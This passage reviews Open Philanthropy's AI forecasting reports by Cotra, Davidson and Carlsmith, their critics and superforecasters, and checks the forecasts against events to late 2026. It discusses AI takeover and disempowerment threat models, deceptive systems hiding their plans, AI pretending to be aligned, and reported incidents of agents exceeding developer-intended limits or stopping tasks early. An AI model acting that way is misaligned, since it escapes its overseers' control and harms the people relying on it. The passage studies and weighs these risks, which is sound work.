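In his review Thorstad had asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often make under that name:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

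Thorstad argues that only the last claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and that people usually defend the first. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In his view, anyone who forecasts a catastrophe must show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

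An AI system can be misaligned without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about some other goal that achieving it would outweigh the loss. He grants that training often produces unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he finds that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems.

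Thorstad also tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI gives everyone tumours as the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was such an AI and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence against the older worry that a machine would take a careless instruction literally, but weak evidence about Carlsmith's worry, because a deceptive system would understand human morality equally well and would have strong reason to give the same answer. Thorstad similarly notes that a system trying to disempower humanity would gain nothing by revealing its plans.

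In the discussion of a later essay about when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith acknowledged that instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report, and cited Garfinkel's review as an example of this criticism. He still thought it reasonable to expect a misaligned planner to seek power in some situations. But a disaster requires it to seek power in the situations it actually encounters, which depends on how well people control its objectives, abilities and circumstances. He said his 2021 discussion of these was more a list of difficulties than a direct argument that control would fail.

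Carlsmith thought that something closer to the classic argument applies once a system could take over very easily and in many different ways. For weaker systems he saw no clean argument, only difficulties that become more worrying as a takeover becomes easier. This concedes much of Thorstad's objection. It also makes the case depend more on overwhelmingly capable AI, as the older arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky did. The part of the argument with the least support is now the danger Carlsmith's report had described, which could grow gradually through many systems, none of them all-powerful.

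### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Soares and Kokotajlo suspected that the multi-stage fallacy had biased Carlsmith's result, even though he had tried to guard against it. Soares considered someone who puts every step near 50% to seem reasonably uncertain. Whatever the subject, six such steps multiply to 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) and three multiply to 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected Carlsmith's method more than the evidence.

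Small errors in each probability also compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives six premises 70% each gets 12%, but someone who gives them 60% each, perhaps to avoid sounding overconfident, gets 5%.

On the other hand, people answering the same six questions got anything from 0.00002% to 69%, so the format does not force everyone towards the same number. A better test is to compare each person's product with the same person's estimate of the whole:

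- Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and thought the true figure was higher than both.
- Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%.
- Garfinkel's answers multiply to 0.4%. He later wrote that he was surprised by how small this was and would have predicted a couple of per cent.

All three products are too low by the person's own standards, which is what the fallacy would produce. Part of the gap may instead arise because Soares was also counting catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and Kokotajlo may have done the same. Garfinkel's figure is the strongest evidence of this bias, since he had no wish to make the risk look large and his figure was still too low by a factor of about five. But multiplying it by five gives only 2%, so the bias cannot explain most of the difference between his estimate and Soares's.

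Soares's proposed remedy was to break survival, as well as catastrophe, into the conditions it requires. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. If there is a 40% chance of survival when at least one condition fails, the overall chance rises to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%.

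Carlsmith also argued that some events do require several things to happen. Nobody would call it a fallacy to multiply the probabilities that a particular person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In his view, AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to solve it, and reasonable people can be uncertain about each separately. This seems right, but it supports his three-premise version better than the six-premise one.

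He conceded that some premises might be more closely linked than his numbers reflected. If AI systems can cause $1 trillion of damage, it may be quite likely that they can also disempower humanity, and he told Soares that he had been considering revising the disempowerment premise for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would bring his overall estimate to 10%, close to the figure he adopted in May 2022, although he never gave this as the reason for the change.

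Lifland thought that the question itself made people too optimistic. Readers asked about a catastrophe tend to picture one dangerous system and judge whether people could stop it, but safety requires that nobody releases such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 65%. Lifland compared this to a board game in which players aim for positions that are very likely to win, and he wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach such a position. Carlsmith agreed that the report could put more emphasis on the need to reach one, but he thought that forecasting good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. The anonymous engineer expected far fewer organizations to be able to build APS systems than can emit carbon. With two developers instead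 of ten, the chance of a disaster in the example above falls to 19%.

Kokotajlo argued that even a little trust in pessimists should raise a reader's estimate of the risk. Carlsmith put a similar argument to Soares, whose three premises imply a 90% chance of catastrophe if APS systems arrive. If a reader accepts Carlsmith's 65% chance that they arrive and gives Soares a one in ten chance of being right about everything else, the reader must put the risk at about 6% or more, already above Carlsmith's total of 5%. Trusting optimists has much less effect, since a one in ten chance that Thorstad is right lowers the 5% only to 4.5%. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on how much trust the pessimists have earned.

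### The superforecasters

Another way to choose between such different answers is to ask people who have predicted other things accurately. Superforecasters are selected for unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events in the near future. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a project to have some of them review the report. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the project and paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to carry it out.

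Twenty-one superforecasters, some of them experts on AI, first wrote reviews alone, using nearly the same form. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their own estimates. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final answers.

| | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith, 2021 |
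|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment much harder | 58% | 40% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six premises | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their first three medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they thought it more likely that people will have strong reasons to build such systems and find it hard to make them safe. But given those conditions, their medians imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with his 25%. Like Aschenbrenner, they evidently expected people to contain the damage.

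The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the overall probability was 1%. The multi-stage fallacy could produce a difference in this direction, but medians can differ this way even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people give two premises 90% and 40%, 40% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, and these multiply to 25%. But the individual products are 36%, 36% and 25%, so their median is 36%. Good Judgment asked each superforecaster to compare the product of their own estimates with a direct estimate, which is a fairer test for the fallacy.

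The superforecasters also answered broader questions. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. If AGI arrives by then, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. The two arrival forecasts are compatible because AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

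Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He admitted that he would have become more confident if their numbers had been higher than his, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they were lower. He was least inclined to defer on whether losing control would be a catastrophe, since he regarded that as largely an ethical question. That question accounts for only a small part of the disagreement, because replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians to only 0.5%.

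A separate forecasting tournament on threats to humanity produced a similar pattern. The median superforecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100, and the median expert gave 12%. The two groups' estimates did not converge after discussion, but one participant recalled that their subgroup had hardly any discussion and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in depth.

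The format of the answer may also matter a great deal when the risks are small. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about the tournament, cited a finding that members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The reader wanted to know whether experts and superforecasters would do the same. Carlsmith, his reviewers and Good Judgment's panel all gave percentages.

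## Comparison with events: how the forecasts have fared since 2021

Nobody can score the answers to Carlsmith's questions until 2070, but we can already check parts of the earlier reports. Cotra's is the easiest to check because it depends on three rates that researchers have since measured: how fast spending on training grows, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how fast algorithms improve. Multiplying these rates gives the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training times the gain from better algorithms.

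### Cotra's growth rates

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He found her forecasts of spending and hardware prices close. Most of the gap came from algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they became about three times as efficient each year.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alexander estimates that AGI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more. Reaching that level would take about 22 years if training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s.

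Even the slower pace of 3.6-fold a year gives an earlier date than Cotra's median of 2050, because it is faster than the growth she assumed for most of the period she modelled. Her assumed rates from 2025 combine to about 2.5-fold a year, and growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at that pace.

The table extends each pace from GPT-3 to the medians of Cotra's six anchors.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
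|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2031 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2039 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 10% | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2056 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2064 | 2051 | 2037 |

By 2031, at the fastest pace, developers would reach anchors to which Cotra gave 65% of her weight. These dates don't account for her limits on budgets and technical progress, which matter a good deal. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 would require algorithms almost 180,000 times as efficient as those of 2020.

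Alexander took his measurements from *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), an assessment of a related model. That model, by Davidson (2023), extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. It predicted that AI would be able to do all economically valuable work by about 2040. Crox reran it with newer data from Epoch AI and got about 2030.

Alexander attributes this shift entirely to the growth rates, but Crox attributes only about half of it to them. Faster growth in effective compute brings the date forward to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's estimate of the computation needed for full automation, which he cut from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's model to work out how much more computation it would take to do all of them. The 2.5% is a rough guess, and Crox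 acknowledged that 0.25% or 15% would change the answer substantially.

The forecasts of computation also match Crox's figures less well than Alexander's summary suggests. Under Davidson's 2023 settings, the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 1.9-fold a year, but the measured growth is four- to fivefold. That error is about as large as the one about algorithms. Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices have been more accurate, but she projected that budgets would grow only 1.4-fold a year from 2025, and Crox put the recent rate at about 2.5-fold.

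She underestimated algorithmic progress because she started from a study of image classifiers and assumed slower progress than it found. According to Alexander, later research found that the rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier is easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings. The most capable systems had much more room for improvement, so she should have adjusted the rate up, not down. Even the study's own rate, which halved the computation needed every 16 months, was too slow, since a threefold yearly gain halves it about every seven and a half months.

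### Who had noticed

Yudkowsky came closest to the problem in 2021, when he rejected the 50-fold gain that Cotra's rate implied for the previous 15 years. If the recent rate of threefold a year had held throughout, the gain would have been about 14 million-fold. Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing that the evidence for this input was thin. Marius Hobbhahn correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, but he had two more years of data.

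Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting how progress would come. As of early 2026, Alexander sees no sign of the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected. He considers the nearest candidate, the 2024 introduction of models that do more computation before answering, too small a change to count. Much of Yudkowsky's dispute with Karnofsky depended on whether systems like GPT would keep improving, and Karnofsky has so far been right that they would. Yudkowsky also argued that either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones first. Alexander credits him for this, since both possibilities pointed to a date before 2050.

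Another weakness went largely unnoticed until 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed David Schneider-Joseph's criticism of how Cotra estimated the efficiency of existing technology relative to nature. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that these are almost no evidence about the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard this before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

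Forecasts simpler than Cotra's may prove more accurate. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the brain's computing speed to predict AGI in the late 2020s. If they are right, Cotra's more careful treatment of the computation needed for training will have made her forecast worse. Moravec used the same method, though, and his prediction for 2010 was wrong.

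*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* draws the harsher lesson that nobody should publish an estimate with so many caveats. Its author once had to forecast the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars, and told their bosses that no useful estimate was possible. But Cotra's caveats were accurate, and because she published her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, others could find and correct the error in it.

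### Cotra's later dates

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, mainly because she thought she had set the bar too high. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including science, but now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, they would need only one year once they had AI researchers that sped up the field tenfold.

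This also weakened her argument for long training horizons. A model that writes code for AI experiments does work similar to its training data, so it may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. One reader had heard that newer data suggested algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, and asked whether she still assumed it took two and a half years.

Some of the evidence in 2022 pointed to later dates for transformative AI. New experiments implied that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, faster than Ajeya Cotra had assumed. She was also surprised that companies were not selling more useful products based on language models.

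In January 2026, Cotra reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached $30.5 billion in December 2025, compared with the $17 billion she had predicted. She had overestimated progress on almost all the technical tests in the same set of predictions, so her forecasts were not uniformly too cautious.

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of AI progress in software was too cautious. She now works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the software tasks that a system completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Cotra expected the best result by the end of the year to be 24 hours. By February one model had reached about 12, although the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised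 her year-end guess to over 100.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten of her other January predictions. By August, AI systems had earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open research questions, but they were still far from organizing a wedding for 100 guests on their own. Overall, she found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, and wrote that AI research could accelerate explosively that year.

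She did not think it the most likely outcome. In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she expected AI to be able to continue AI research without people, however slowly, within a couple of years. She thought it might take a couple more years for AI to contribute more to the research than people do, and less than another year for people to become a hindrance. She had similarly told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. These milestones differ from transformative AI, so they are not directly comparable with her 2050 median, but they put the decisive changes about 20 years earlier.

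Some evidence also bears on horizon length, which Cotra had called her biggest source of uncertainty. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AI agents that did several months' worth of human work on large software projects. The agents wrote tests for their own programs and kept fixing errors, so an early mistake rarely ruined the project. This suggests that a system can do long tasks without training on outcomes that take months to appear. But Greenblatt found that the agents' judgement was poor and slower to improve on tasks with no easy test, such as choosing which research idea to pursue.

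Alexander goes too far when he says that METR's measurements rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed in training to tell a better system from a worse one. Greenblatt's agents are a reason to distinguish between these measures.

### Davidson's low starting point

Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. That looks very low in late 2026, given what AI systems can now do, but it could still be a reasonable starting point before taking that evidence into account.

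Bayes' rule shows how to combine Davidson's estimate with later evidence. His 8% probability of AGI by 2036 means odds of 11.5 to 1 against. To make the odds even, the evidence must be 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If there is no AGI by the end of 2025, his estimate falls to 4.6%, and the evidence must be about 21 times as likely. The evidence from the last few years could plausibly be that strong.

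Even the arrival of AGI in 2027 would not refute the 8% forecast, because events with that probability do happen. Testing the method would require applying it to many technologies and checking whether about the predicted share arrive by the forecast dates.

Davidson's central case assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2036. In the discussion of *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. At the growth rate Crox reports, spending would pass $1 billion about a year later. Correcting this input would raise Davidson's estimate by a few percentage points, since even a thousandfold increase in the spending limit added only six points in the simplest version of his computation method.

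Current forecasts differ by more than 20 years. Among the earliest are those of the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one of his median forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast was for AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a slight further change.

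The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) made a much larger one. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

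*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

That assumption makes the answers hard to compare with other forecasts. Davidson's figures give AGI an 11% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2100. If it arrives this century, the odds that it arrives by 2050 are slightly better than even, about what the panel said. The panel's dates alone therefore don't show that its members were more confident than Davidson's isolated forecaster. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of the progress that persuaded the AI Futures Project.

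The AI Futures Project's forecast needs much stronger evidence. If Davidson's remaining 4.6% is spread evenly over the years to 2036, the chance of AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027 is less than 1%. Raising that to between 35% and 65% requires evidence that is roughly 60 to 200 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. One company's estimate cannot easily provide evidence that strong, so the forecast must also depend on the broader record of recent progress and on the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development.

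### Economic growth so far

AI has had a small effect on total output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Much of the construction money goes to imports, which do not add to American output. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

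His 0.3% measures spending on AI and is a poor guide to the work AI does. It is also a gain in the level of output, so it does not imply that growth will be 0.3 percentage points faster every year.

So far this fits Benjamin Jones's expectation of slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks. It does not refute Davidson's claim, which is about an economy where machines can do all the work. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with an elasticity of one-half, unlimited AI labour in 1% of tasks raises output by about 2%, while in 90% of tasks it multiplies output by 100. A small gain today therefore suggests that AI has taken over few tasks, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over nearly all of them.

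The gap between test results and economic effects is more informative. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI compiled with hundreds of experts. Soon after its release, one model matched the experts, yet the economic impact of AI remained muted. The test may omit whatever makes real jobs hard to automate, which would support Jones's view, or companies may need time to change how they work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that about 20 years passed between personal computers becoming invaluable for most jobs and being used in them, and suggests ten years for AI. Slow adoption would delay the explosive growth Davidson describes but not prevent it.

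Davidson's argument also depends on machines building more machines, and there is especially little evidence about this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, discuss when AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

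Lee cited a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well on pavements six years earlier. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and low profits held them back. Cotra replied that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that their main weakness is intelligence, which AI developers are improving quickly. If she is right, progress in software will soon make existing robot designs much more useful. Lee thinks the robots' hands, batteries and durability are also far from good enough.

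The word "AGI" no longer reliably shows what people expect. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a 2024 panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. About seven of the ten panellists thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030, but eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, she found that they meant something much milder than the moderator's definition.

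### Recent conduct and Carlsmith's premises

So far, events have provided much more evidence about Carlsmith's early premises than about his later ones. The first two, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them, look more likely than they did in 2021. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long projects, and their revenue shows strong demand for capable AI. These agents do not clearly meet every part of Carlsmith's definition, but they make Thorstad's 20% estimate for the incentives premise look much too low. Raising Carlsmith's first two probabilities to 95% each, with the others unchanged, increases his total from 5% to about 9%.

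The difficulty of alignment is harder to judge. Greenblatt noted in his Redwood Research post that his agents sometimes stopped before finishing a task, which he counted as mundane misalignment. He could mostly compensate for it with the software that directed them. Such faults suggest that developers do not fully control what their systems try to do, but stopping early is not a form of power-seeking.

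The incidents are evidence that a capable agent can exceed the limits its developers intended when doing so helps it reach its goal, which is part of what Carlsmith predicted. They are weaker evidence for the danger he had in mind, because the models were trying to complete the tasks they had received, and false information from the testers contributed to the mistake. Anthropic did not find that the models were seeking lasting power for some other purpose. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents show that these agents took power they could use, but not that they were willing to disempower humanity.

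Developers' plans have some bearing on the premise that people will use dangerous systems anyway. Cotra said in the 2025 interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intended to rely increasingly on AI systems in their safety work. Checking everything these systems do slows progress, but failing to do so may give them enough power to take over. Carlsmith expected competition to push developers towards taking such risks, but the plans do not show whether they will.

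For the later premises, there are still mainly forecasts rather than events. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 0.5% chance that, by the end of the year, some AI systems would be operating beyond the control of any person or organization and even the American military could not stop them. She thought that if this happened, it would most likely be after AI research had suddenly become fully automated. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could contain AI systems that had already done $1 trillion of damage, and Cotra's figure is not evidence on that question.

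## Publication, review and use of the reports

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and later led the team behind the reports. When he left for the AI company Anthropic in 2025, he recalled that the team had originally wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers to be able to understand their views about AI, and then either agree or tell them where they were going wrong. The model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations of how much good a donation does, for example by paying for bed nets against malaria. The team expected few people to study the reports in depth, but wanted others to be able to spot-check them.

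### The form of the reports

Cotra released her report only as a draft. She wrote that it was unfinished and did not represent an institutional view, and asked people not to share it widely in a "low bandwidth way", presumably meaning as a number without its caveats. Open Philanthropy still included it in its 2024 list of key writings by staff, beside reports it had formally published.

| Report | Form | Whose view | Who chose the reviewers | Published reviews | Author's replies | Changes |
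|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 2020, on growth | Web report | Author's | No review | None | None | None linked to a review |
| Carlsmith, 2020, on the brain | Web report | Author's | Open Philanthropy | None, but over 20 conversations with experts | None published | Unknown, since the reviews are private |
| Cotra, September 2020 | Shared draft with a spreadsheet | Author's, with a disclaimer | Open Philanthropy | A public folder, including Roodman's comments | Answered questions online | Separate update in 2022 |
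| Davidson, March 2021, on timelines | Web report | Author's | Open Philanthropy | 3 | Yes | Rounded the result and added a warning about precision |
| Carlsmith, April 2021, on power-seeking | Shared draft, then a preprint, a shorter version and a book chapter | Author's | Open Philanthropy; Good Judgment for the superforecasters | 12, plus 21 by superforecasters | To some | Note in 2022 raising the estimate |
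| Davidson, June 2021, on explosive growth | Web report | Author's | Open Philanthropy | At least 4 | Yes | Relied less on the historical growth ratio and stated the condition for acceleration more generally |

The reviews of Davidson's timelines report came early enough to improve it. Hanson dated his more than three months before publication. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking circulated for about eight months before he published the first ten reviews, so anyone who read it that summer had only his own account of the objections. He later made a concession about instrumental convergence in the discussion of another essay, where a reader of the report would be unlikely to find it.

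### What open review could and could not do

A reader asked Carlsmith why his reviewers included so few mainstream machine learning researchers. He replied that the team had approached some reviewers to learn how thoughtful readers from different backgrounds would react, and that others had answered a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He would have welcomed more reviews from machine learning researchers, but finding out what they thought had not been a priority.

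Five of the twelve reviewers already worked on AI risk or on forecasting advanced AI: Soares, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Nanda and Garfinkel. Their median estimate of catastrophe is 30%, compared with 2% for the other seven. Studying the subject closely may lead people to see the danger, or people who already see the danger may choose to study it. Either way, Open Philanthropy could have obtained a much higher or lower overall median by inviting a different mix of reviewers.

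Some reviewers also depended on Open Philanthropy for money. In his account of 2020, Karnofsky listed the Global Priorities Institute among its major grantees. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works and which had also received grants from Open Philanthropy. These financial ties did not produce agreement, though such ties might make a reviewer more polite. Soares gave the highest estimate of all, and the philosophers disagreed widely.

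Readers can't tell whether the academic economist who declined to publish a review was more or less worried than the other reviewers, or why the economist wanted privacy. No editor had the power to reject a report. The authors decided which objections to answer and which to act on, so readers have to judge for themselves whether a reply succeeds.

Because the reviews were published, anyone could read them and see who was right when Davidson and a critic disagreed about how negative the reviews of his two reports were. But Simon and Vasco did not analyse the reviews when they checked whether Karnofsky had interpreted the reports correctly in his own forecast. They largely agreed with him.

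Davidson also posted the introduction to his timelines report on a public forum and offered to answer questions, which drew arguments from people who had not been selected as reviewers. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader proposed treating oneself as a random member of the group of people who ever wonder when AI will arrive. If the group keeps doubling in size, half its members belong to the last doubling before AI arrives, so a typical member should expect AI fairly soon. Someone in 1970 could have made the same argument and been wrong, although few people were asking the question then.

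### Before or after the decision

According to Cotra, her question of when transformative AI would arrive mattered for Open Philanthropy's budget. The organization's main donors wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so its spending would have to grow. In 2018 and early 2019, staff were deciding which causes should receive most of the increase. They had been relying on Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and the conversations behind it, and Cotra thought this was the most urgent factual question to settle.

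The published plans do not show that her answer changed the budget. For 2021, Karnofsky expected to recommend over $200 million to the same causes as the year before. He linked none of the AI grants he highlighted to a report, and some of them continued support for existing grantees, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He wrote only that Roodman's report might help inform future priorities. In its post on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy said the research was relevant to how much it should prioritize AI and how it should choose among AI projects, but gave no example of a choice that had changed.

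Karnofsky's plan gives one clear example from another part of the organization, where two of his colleagues had built a model of how quickly to spend money on causes with near-term benefits. He credited the model with informing a decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities.

The forecasts also gave Karnofsky little reason to change course on AI. In 2016 he had based the priority of AI on a 10% probability for 2036. Cotra's model gave a higher probability, and Davidson's starting estimate was slightly lower, at 8%.

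Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority four years before the first report appeared, so the reports explained an existing decision. Cotra intended hers to inform a later decision about how far to expand, and it may have done so in meetings that left no public record. Carlsmith wrote that the team had a "direct path from research to concrete impact", but he did not name a grant that one of the reports had changed.

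Research that explains an earlier decision can still be honest. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's low estimate for 2100 alongside Cotra's high one, and a team that only wanted to justify its budget would have had little reason to publish the low estimate.

### Karnofsky's public version

The reports had a clearer effect on public argument. In 2021 Karnofsky used them in "The Most Important Century", a series of blog posts for a general audience. He argued that advanced AI could quickly transform civilization, that it might well arrive this century, and that people alive today might therefore be living at an extraordinarily important time. Carlsmith said the series summarized and expanded on much of the team's research.

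Public summaries of the long reports left out some important findings. In an interview about the series, Karnofsky said that all the available methods of estimation, though imperfect, pointed to this century, and usually to well before its end. He did not convey that Davidson's central estimate gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100.

### Grants for more research

The grants that followed most directly from the reports funded more work on the same questions. Open Philanthropy recommended $188,558 to Epoch for "worldview investigations" about AI, in addition to general support grants of $1.96 million and $6.92 million. Davidson commented in detail on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch's guide to his timelines report. Epoch also collected data that Crox later used to update Davidson's 2023 model, so Open Philanthropy funded some of the evidence against its own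 staff's forecasts.

In March 2023 it launched a contest for new arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that it drew 135 submissions. Six winning entries shared $225,000:

- $50,000 each: Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability that would leave an AI's alignment behind.
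- $37,500 each: David Wheaton put the chance that AI systems would by default pretend to be aligned at below 1%. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the danger from classes of comparable events.
- $25,000 each: Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than experts. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organization's view of AI, but did not report that anyone there had changed an estimate.

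In his December 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money had gone to people who argued for later AI or lower risk, although events had since pushed opinion the other way. Most of the winners did argue for one or the other, but this does not establish bias, because nobody outside the panel knows how good the other 129 entries were or how many argued for greater danger. The judges said they had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Another participant in the discussion thought Open Philanthropy had run the contest only because the FTX Future Fund had started one before collapsing.

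The prizes, the $188,558 for Epoch and the $231,000 for the superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report total about $720,000. This is less than half of one per cent of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2020 alone.

### Yudkowsky's charge

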